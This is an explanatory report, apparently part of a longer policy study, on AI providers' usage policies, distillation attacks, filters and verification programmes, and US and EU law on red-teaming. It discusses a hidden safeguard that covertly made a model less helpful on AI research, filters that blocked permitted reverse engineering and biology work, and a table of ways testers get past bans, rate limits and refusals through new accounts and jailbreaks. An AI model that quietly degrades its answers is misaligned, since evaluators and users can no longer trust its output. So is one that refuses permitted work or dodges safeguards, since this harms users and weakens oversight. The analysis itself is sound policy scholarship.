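Some attempts to extract reasoning also help OpenAI. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 outside researchers told the company about a vulnerability similar to one that a distillation campaign had exploited in July. Researchers who looked for such a flaw today without permission would probably breach the new clause.

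### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went beyond contract terms in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model had filters that sent some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, and users could see when this happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, also described a safeguard that users would not see. If a request seemed to concern the development of frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguard would make it less helpful. Anthropic's examples included work on pretraining pipelines and AI chip design.

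Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to the passage on 10 June. It listed three possible methods: modifying the user's prompt, using steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It pointed out that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms, and that the safeguard would enforce this rule against the people most willing to break it. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in general, but users would never know whether it had weakened a particular answer.

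Researchers objected strongly. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Zeff's report for WIRED, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade performance on machine-learning research without telling the user. Will Brown of the open-source AI start-up Prime Intellect said developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules. He also worried about the outside firms that test frontier models for safety and reliability.

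The concern about testing was well founded. Evaluators often measure how well a model can do AI research, because a model that speeds up its own development could be dangerous. These tests require sending the kind of request that the safeguard targeted. The results could have understated Fable 5's abilities, and evaluators would have had no way to tell. The small share of traffic affected is not very reassuring, since these tests could easily fall within it.

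Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. The company apologised and told Zeff it had "made the wrong trade-off". On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a safeguard that switches the user to one of its Opus models, and users now see when this happens.

Anthropic made the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. It argued that Claude had become increasingly good at accelerating AI research, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It also said that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because a hidden one is harder to probe and evade, so the company could target it more narrowly. The visible version has to be broader and interrupts more harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but thought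 Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

Visible refusals are still much better for evaluators, who can count them, report them and leave those tasks out of a score. Evaluators can't do any of this if the model quietly gives worse answers.

### Security, copying and competition

Providers defend output-training clauses mainly on safety grounds. OpenAI argues in its policy that a model trained on another model's answers can acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument about malicious actors. A copied model may be able to write the same attack code as the original, and its new owner has no obligation to add filters or monitor accounts.

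On the day its new section took effect, OpenAI published some evidence in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei reports that OpenAI trained small models on coding and defensive security work, and that those that learned from another model's exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from summaries. This is a good reason to think exposed reasoning helps people copy dangerous skills, but it doesn't show how often copied models lack safeguards, which depends on what their developers do next.

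According to Toner, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million distillation interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. OpenAI's September 2026 report described a smaller campaign to extract reasoning. Johnson recounts that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but published no technical evidence for this.

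The US government has sided with the companies. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though they also called distillation itself "a legitimate and useful technique". Providers also use measures other than contracts to prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

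These campaigns involve far more data than most safety research. The imagined sycophancy study needs 5,000 answers, while the campaigns against Claude involved about 3,200 times as many interactions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a threshold below which its clause on training with model outputs stops applying, although a threshold would allow many small studies at little risk.

Critics argue that the clauses also protect the leading companies from competition. Brown told Zeff that Anthropic seemed to be "starting to pull the ladder up behind them". OpenAI's wording lends some support to this view, because it bans training models that are substitutes for its own, regardless of safety. A rival with excellent safeguards would break the rule, even though a company that trained a specialised model with no safeguards might not. Anthropic's ban on training any model avoids this inconsistency,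 but its separate non-compete clauses are openly commercial. The commentary on Fable 5's system card suggests that Anthropic was probably motivated by both competition and safety, and describes both motives as legitimate.

The companies' own practices complicate the argument. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by Nathan Lambert, describes distillation from closed models as standard in the industry and a long-standing grey area. The court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Academic work has also depended on distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* mentions prominent early research on reasoning that built on Google's Gemini. The research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models, which Lambert helped to develop, from a mixture of open and closed models. If providers enforced their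 clauses strictly against everyone, institutes like Ai2 might have to release weaker models, which would leave independent testers who use open models to avoid the providers' other rules with less capable models to work with.

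## Rules on using a model to test other systems

People also use models as testing tools. They ask Claude Code, or OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to find flaws in websites and examine the software inside household devices, and some scientists use Claude to plan experiments on viruses. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning the same steps can help a defender or an attacker. For example, finding the flaws in a bank's website can help the bank repair them or help a thief, and research on how a virus spreads can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon.

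A tester's credentials do not always show whether the work is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into. Scientists may not even know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

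### What the policies allow

Anthropic forbids users to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" in a system without its owner's authorisation. A user can therefore break the rule by finding a flaw in a stranger's website, even if they do nothing with it. The same section bans unauthorised access, bypassing security controls such as log-in systems, and writing malware.

The section exempts research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns, operates or has the owner's authorisation to test. It also exempts work within the scope of an authorised bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy, so a bounty hunter does not need individual permission. All of this work must still comply with the law.

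Devices that people buy are a harder case. The buyer of a television owns the hardware, but the manufacturer usually keeps the copyright in the software. Under Anthropic's rule, the buyer most naturally counts as the system's owner. However, Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that copyright and the software licence determine whether someone may take the software apart.

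Another entry in Anthropic's policy forbids circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", with no exception for research. A tester who has Claude write jailbreaks for a rival company's chatbot may break this rule unless the rival has agreed to the test. The entry appears in a list of frauds and scams, so Anthropic probably had dishonest schemes in mind.

OpenAI's wording is much shorter. Its October 2025 version banned destroying, compromising or breaching "another's system or property", and gave "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example. The current policy also forbids breaching another's system. Because the rule covers only "another's" system, people can test their own, and a hired tester can argue that a break-in the owner requested is not a breach. Finding a flaw is not obviously a breach either, so OpenAI may permit some uninvited research that Anthropic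 forbids, unless OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing covers it.

Anthropic forbids users to "modify, design, or test biological or chemical agents" to adjust properties such as lethality or transmissibility, with no exception for authorised research. Taken literally, the ban covers weakening a virus to make a vaccine, because that also adjusts its virulence. Anthropic presumably does not intend this, since the ban appears in the section on weapons.

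### Filters on permitted work

Claude may decline to help with work that the policy allows. Anthropic uses classifiers as filters on its newer models. According to Cornelißen, when a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and keeps the session there until the user switches back.

Penetration tests, in which someone tries to break into a system with its owner's permission, trigger this switch "frequently, often on the first request", according to Anthropic's documentation. Practice hacking contests also trigger it. Anthropic tells users that the switch is normal for such work and does not count against their accounts.

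### Verification programmes

Security professionals who want fewer interruptions can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers. All three include Mythos, a restricted line of models. The Fable models offer Mythos's abilities to the public, but with stronger filters.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | Target for a decision |
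|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | None |

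Individuals have to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and attest to security measures, which include background checks for the two higher tiers. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A firm without one must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work, so a one-person consultancy without a credential could fail to qualify. Universities may apply to the programme, but Anthropic's evidence requirements for this tier describe companies' in-house teams, testing firms and government teams. An academic group that writes exploits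 to study them would have to apply as one of these.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", so a European power company that applies must accept that a foreign government will take part.

At first, approval covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug-bounty work. A consultant who tests a bank's website needs the bank's permission, a suitable tier and a separate approval for client work. That approval takes about another week.

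Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic gives no refusal rate, so it is hard to judge how selective the programme is. While Anthropic refines its filters, they may still block permitted work by approved users. The usage policy still applies in full, so approval does not authorise anyone to jailbreak Claude.

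Access for biologists is more limited. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, Fable models block professional queries about biology and drug development, which leaves researchers in biology and chemistry with the Opus models. Anthropic is working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants. In September 2026, IntuitionLabs described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, invites life sciences researchers to apply.

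OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and says it is being deliberately conservative.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is called Daybreak. Cornelißen reports that one part, Daybreak Blue, gives verified users access for defensive work, though OpenAI does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists an expansion of Daybreak on 10 August 2026 and a version for "frontline defenders" on 3 September.

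### The reverse-engineering dispute

In autumn 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it easy to have Claude Code or Codex work out how a device's software operates. This often involves decompiling, which turns a finished program back into code people can read. Owners used the tool to install new operating systems on televisions, remove advertising and revive gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, published by 404 Media on 10 November, that many of these owners had begun to run into blocks.

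The most serious complaints concerned Codex. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, from the news site VPNLab.io, dates the first to 12 October, when a user reported losing a four-year-old account after trying the tool. On 23 October, a user called log4j, who had been working on Samsung televisions, reported a ban that cost about $500. OpenAI cited "cyber abuse", but log4j denied using Codex to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Another developer reported a warning on 2 November after a security review of their own code. Outsiders cannot check what else these users did with their accounts.

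OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex". Gogineni blamed "difficult decision boundaries" and said a fix was coming. The post was not an official statement, but it fits the written policy, since a person's own television is not "another's system". OpenAI also acknowledges in its Codex documentation that legitimate activity can trigger its safeguards. The company has not said how many accounts it restricted or whether it will restore them.

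Claude Code users reported refusals but not bans. One wrote that "Claude is refusing to decompile anything". Other complaints, which began in September, came from someone studying the network driver for their own 3D printer and someone taking apart an old game. Anthropic has confirmed that its filters cover vulnerability analysis of compiled programs, which is closely related to reverse engineering. Cornelißen found no response from Anthropic specifically about reverse engineering.

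Anthropic's documentation describes a switch to Opus 4.8, whereas users describe outright refusals. Both could be accurate, because Opus 4.8 may block some of the requests that reach it. The Cyber Verification Program used to cover Opus 4.8, which suggests that this model has cyber filters too.

Koebler argues that big AI companies are protecting other big companies from customers who remove restrictions on their devices, but the evidence for a deliberate crackdown on reverse engineering is thin. Neither company's policy bans the practice, and Matt Brown, a penetration tester who spoke to 404 Media, said that every such block he had seen fell into the "cyber" category. That makes it more likely that filters aimed at criminal hackers were blocking device owners by accident. Koebler also mentions that Decomp.wtf, a tool for reverse engineering games, closed, but VPNLab.io reports that its developer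 shut it down after other people who decompile games objected.

Koebler's argument is stronger for games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports restrictions that Anthropic imposed deliberately. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), developers complain that the restrictions block even commissioned work. A studio that hires someone to recreate its own old game could therefore find that Claude Code won't help.

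### The biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned the accounts involved but did not say that the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders have little way to check its judgment. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling".

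In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project involved making the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can help people develop vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians. Anthropic investigated partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found that the request had come through a platform that disguised its users' locations to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

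A second researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these two models provided mainly clerical help with analysis and study design.

The filters on stronger models let other work through. One person used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not block this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Here the filter was more permissive than Anthropic's policy as written, which covers any adjustment to virulence.

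Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, largely without interruption. Anthropic said this was by design, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These projects studied new compounds, mostly for medical purposes. Anthropic banned the researchers for evading its regional restrictions, so the bans do not show that their research broke the rules on biology.

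### Why filters and policies disagree

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks permitted work and a false negative when it lets through work it should have stopped. The blocks on people studying their own televisions were probably false positives, and OpenAI's engineer more or less conceded this. The toxin research may have been a false negative, but that depends on what the scientists meant to do, which Anthropic does not claim to know.

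Loosening a filter generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic changed its biology filter in August 2026 and then diverted about 85% fewer requests to another model. Many of the earlier diversions were probably unnecessary. A strict filter is still easier to justify for requests about viruses than for requests about televisions, because a single false negative about viruses could lead to many deaths.

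The harm from a false positive also depends on how the company responds. A switch to Opus 4.8 may give the user somewhat worse answers, while a ban cuts off every project on the account. By blocking individual requests instead of banning accounts, OpenAI could have spared device owners much of the harm without loosening its filter.

Better filters would not remove the disagreement entirely, because a filter often lacks the facts needed to apply the policy. Anthropic's rule on computer systems depends on ownership and authorisation, but the classifier can assess only the task, as Cornelißen points out. Two people could submit the same television software, one to remove advertising from a set at home and the other to attack everyone who owns that model. Asking users whether they own the television would not distinguish the two, because an attacker could also say yes.

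Anthropic concluded from the biology cases that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. These programmes can provide information that a prompt lacks, such as where an applicant works and what safety controls the laboratory has. They are less useful for finding out what an institution will do with the results. A Biopreparat scientist who had genuine credentials and believed the project was innocent might well have passed the screening.

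Blocked users can also switch to other models or regain access. Brown is buying hardware to run models privately, and has used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. The platform behind the chikungunya request began sending refused biology prompts to more permissive models. Its operators regained access to Claude within days of the ban. Claude later helped edit material from the chikungunya project, and that material now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

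## What the law adds when a tester breaks the rules

A provider that objects to a test can block the tester's requests or close the account without going to court. It can also sue for breach of contract, or accuse the tester of breaking laws on hacking or digital locks. None of this is likely to happen to someone who tests in good faith through an ordinary account, and there is no public record of a provider suing such a person over a test of an AI model. The public record may be incomplete, since threatening letters are usually private and OpenAI's contract with American individuals sends most disputes to arbitration.

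### Breach of contract

OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law for their standard American contracts. A company suing for breach in California has to show that there was a contract, that it met its own obligations, that the customer broke a term, and that the breach caused it harm. A tester's good intentions are not a defence. The first three points are usually easy to prove, because the tester accepted the terms to open the account and the provider has a log of the prompts.

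Harm is harder to show. The tester has normally paid for the computing time, and the cost of investigating one account will seldom justify a lawsuit. The liability cap in Anthropic's commercial contract would usually limit the claim too. A provider might lose far more if customers left after reading the tester's report, but it would have to convince a court that they left because of the breach rather than the flaw the tester found.

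A provider could instead ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the testing. It would need to show a threat of harm that money cannot repair. Such harm is plausible from a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, but much less so from a bias audit.

US law partly protects what testers publish. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or "performance assessments". The Act probably helps an individual who reports that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it does not excuse a jailbreak used to get the evidence.

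### When X sued its critics

The best-known attempt to use terms of service against critical researchers comes from social media. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, used software to collect posts from X, which X's terms forbade. The group then published research criticising X for leaving up what the group considered disinformation. X sued in July 2023. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers.

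A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for lost advertising, but the advertisers had reacted to what CCDH published, not to how it collected the posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a similar argument that the institute and other civil liberties groups had made to the court, that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages for criticism that hurt their reputation.

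The ruling is encouraging for testers who publish their findings, but a trial court's decision does not bind other judges, and X said at the time that it would appeal. The judge relied in part on a California statute against lawsuits that target speech, and some states have no equivalent. Much of the judge's reasoning would not apply to a provider that asked only for its investigation costs. CCDH also had to defend itself for eight months before it won, and a graduate student could hardly afford such a defense.

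The closest example involving AI is OpenAI's allegation that The New York Times hacked its products. The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, citing as evidence prompts that had made ChatGPT reproduce its articles. OpenAI made the allegation in February 2024, when it asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which considered the legal risks to AI researchers, describes the allegation as "vague". Still, the allegation shows that a provider may raise a tester's methods in court once the findings threaten the provider.

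### US computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. For years, courts disagreed about whether people exceeded their authorised access by using it for a forbidden purpose. Under the broader reading, breaking a website's terms could be a federal crime.

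The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* on 3 June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his access.

Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) describes the court's approach as "gates-up-or-down". Under this approach, people exceed their authorized access if they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but their motive for using the areas open to them doesn't matter. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that the government's reading of the CFAA would criminalise even "using a pseudonym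 on Facebook". The Congressional Research Service explains that this reading would have let private terms of service help define a crime.

Breaking a usage policy is, on its own, a weak basis for a hacking charge. A tester with a valid account is using a service that is open to them, and a jailbreak is entered the same way as any other prompt. The provider may have wanted to prevent the answer, but the answer does not obviously come from a closed part of the system. This argument is less convincing if the tester extracts material that the provider hides from all users, such as a model's reasoning. It probably fails if the tester uses a prompt to make a chatbot open another customer's files.

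The Supreme Court also did not decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too, as Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out. A provider might therefore rewrite a ban on testing as a limit on who may access the service. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that such redrafting will not easily create criminal liability, because the court refused to treat a similar rule about police databases as an access restriction. That seems the better reading, but the court did not rule on the point.

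A banned tester who opens another account is probably taking a bigger legal risk than with the original jailbreak, though the relevant ruling is older than *Van Buren*. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a website's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter did.

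### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. They would also decline most cases based only on a breach of contractual limits, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

The promise about research covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. Someone who checks whether a chatbot leaks passwords should qualify. The promise less clearly covers someone who checks whether the chatbot ranks job applicants by race, because a biased answer is not obviously a security flaw. The same doubt applies to tests for sexual or otherwise harmful content.

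These testers can rely more safely on the promise about contractual limits, which applies whatever they are studying. The department says, for example, that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, a common way to look for discrimination, does not in itself justify charges.

The policy guides prosecutors but gives testers no rights, and a later administration can change it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil lawsuits. It also leaves state anti-hacking laws in place, and some of these are even broader than the CFAA, according to EFF's commentary *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022).

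A company suing under the CFAA generally has to show at least $5,000 in losses of a kind the act recognises. X also sued CCDH under the act, and the judge dismissed that claim because X had not shown losses from technological harm, such as damage to its systems.

A company can lose its hacking claim and still win a claim for breach of contract. LinkedIn tried for years to stop hiQ, a data company, from collecting LinkedIn users' public profiles. An appeals court found in 2022 that collecting them probably did not violate the CFAA. Later that year, a trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. But hiQ was selling a product built on LinkedIn's data, so we can't infer much from the sum about what a university group might owe for a jailbreaking study.

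### US copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Breaking that encryption can be illegal even if the person's use of the film would not infringe copyright. Courts can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if every jailbreak prompt counted as one, a study with 10,000 prompts could in theory cost its authors at least $2 million.

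Every three years, the Library of Congress can exempt particular uses from this ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already has an exemption. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another exemption, for research on bias in generative AI.

The bug bounty company HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, supported Weiss and asked for an exemption that also covered other harmful outputs. A group of academics joined them and argued that researchers had avoided some work for fear of losing their accounts and facing legal claims.

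The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research, as did Senator Mark Warner. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quotes Warner's letter, in which he calls the research "essential to ensuring public safety and equity". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, also backed an exemption.

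The opponents were ACT (an association of app developers), the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They said the proposal was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players that happened to contain AI. They also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the providers' contracts, which an exemption could not change.

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed about the contracts. In October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption, and the Library of Congress (2024) adopted her recommendation, effective 28 October. She considered the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but reasoned that even without section 1201, providers would still control their platforms and could close accounts. She also doubted that the researchers' methods violated section 1201.

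| Obstacle | How testers get past it | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
| Account log-in | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | Not circumvention, because the tester enters valid credentials |
| Rate limits | Add delays between requests, or change internet address | Delays are closer to compliance; changing address is probably not circumvention |
| Filters and trained refusals | Write jailbreak prompts, or retrain the model | The safeguards do not control access, because countless other prompts get through, and the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt |

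Perlmutter added that she was not approving these practices. Opening a new account after a ban may comply with section 1201 and still breach the contract or even violate the CFAA.

NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about log-ins and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. Many chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions written by the developer. NTIA argued that if a model is trained not to reveal these instructions, a researcher who extracts them with a jailbreak has circumvented an access control. This is a stronger case than most because the researcher obtains a specific text that someone wrote and tried to protect. Perlmutter still thought the jailbreaks described to her were unlikely to fall under section 1201.

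The supporters had little evidence of legal threats. Their best example was the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and added a warning about legal action to its terms, but there was no sign that it had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption could imply that any research outside it was illegal.

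The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the refusal as partly encouraging, because the reasons for it suggest that common red-teaming methods are lawful under section 1201. Researchers can cite those reasons in court, but a judge need not follow them. The center also warns that breaking encryption for AI research with no security purpose probably remains illegal. Perlmutter noted that hacking into a log-in system could violate the section.

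A future exemption would cover only the act of circumvention, because the U.S. Copyright Office cannot exempt the distribution of tools for it. If a court decided that jailbreaking was circumvention, someone who published an automated jailbreaking program could still face a claim despite the exemption.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round, and on 28 October 2026 it grouped the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030.

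Any new exemption would begin in October 2027. Supporters of an exemption for AI research would need better evidence that section 1201 itself is stopping the research. Perlmutter suggested in 2024 that Congress might wish to act instead, and Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she thought another agency might also be better placed to help.

### Contract terms under EU law

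EU law can make some contract terms unenforceable, which gives European testers arguments that American testers lack. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. If a term is unclear, courts must choose the meaning most favourable to the consumer.

A hobbyist in Lyon could therefore make what looks like a strong argument that OpenAI's undefined ban on "unsolicited safety testing" does not cover a few questions about medicine doses. Showing that a ban on jailbreaking is unfair would be much harder, since a provider has good reasons to stop people from extracting dangerous instructions. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so academics and security consultants generally cannot use it for their work.

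The Software Directive of 2009 also protects professionals. Anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it as they are entitled to. They may also decompile it if they need to in order to make other software work with it. A contract cannot remove these rights, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for observation and testing in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012).

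These rights are settled for conventional software, including an app on the tester's own computer, but they may not extend to the model behind it, because a customer who sends prompts to a provider's server has no copy of the model, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as a computer program. If a court decided both points in testers' favour, a provider could not rely on its contract to forbid them from studying, through ordinary use, how the model works.

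### Computer crime in Europe

Each European country has its own law on hacking, but a 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems sets a common minimum. It requires most member states to punish serious cases of intentional unauthorized access in which the person gets past a security measure. The preamble adds that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not, on its own, lead to criminal liability. This is close to the position in *Van Buren*, though member states can adopt stricter laws.

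Some governments are adding explicit protection for researchers. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), a Latvian consultation on protecting security researchers under the country's cybersecurity law closed on 28 August 2026. Britain is reforming its Computer Misuse Act, but the proposed defence would cover 300 out of 69,600 researchers, according to another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Both reforms concern cybersecurity, so a tester looking for bias might gain little from them.

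### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. These services must give data to researchers whom a national regulator has approved to study "systemic risks", such as effects on elections or children. (The AI Act uses the same phrase for a different set of risks.) The services must also let qualifying researchers use data that is already public.

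In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it had failed to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission objected, among other things, that X's terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting this data themselves, including by scraping. Two years earlier, X had sued CCDH in California over the same kind of collection.

Article 40 is less useful for testing chatbots. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation, but in January 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. The act partly covers the chatbot Grok because X, a designated platform, offers it to users. The Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok in January 2026.

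Even on a designated service, approved researchers get access to data but not permission to attack the product. They could ask for records of how often a safeguard had failed, which an outside tester would struggle to estimate, but they would still need the provider's consent to try to defeat the safeguard.

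## Whether the rules deter safety research, and whether they are justified

Because a lawsuit is unlikely, independent testers who act in good faith mainly risk losing their accounts. It is hard to tell how many hold back because of this. The most detailed evidence is still *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), which has 23 authors, some of whom red-team AI models.

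### What researchers reported in 2024

Longpre and colleagues assessed seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney (which makes an image generator). They checked what access each company gave outsiders, whether it protected them from legal action, and how openly it enforced its rules. The table lists most of their criteria.

| Criterion | Companies that met it, at least partly |
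|---|---|
| Access to more than the model's final answers | OpenAI, Meta |
| Bug bounty for security flaws | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Legal protection for security research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Detailed explanation of how the company enforces its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Some justification when the company blocks a prompt | Google, Inflection |
| Appeals process | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |

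No company fully protected safety research. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if testers reported any harmful outputs, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue them.

These criteria cover what the companies published, not how they treated people. The results are also out of date, because Anthropic now has an appeals form and OpenAI has removed the research exception from its usage policy.

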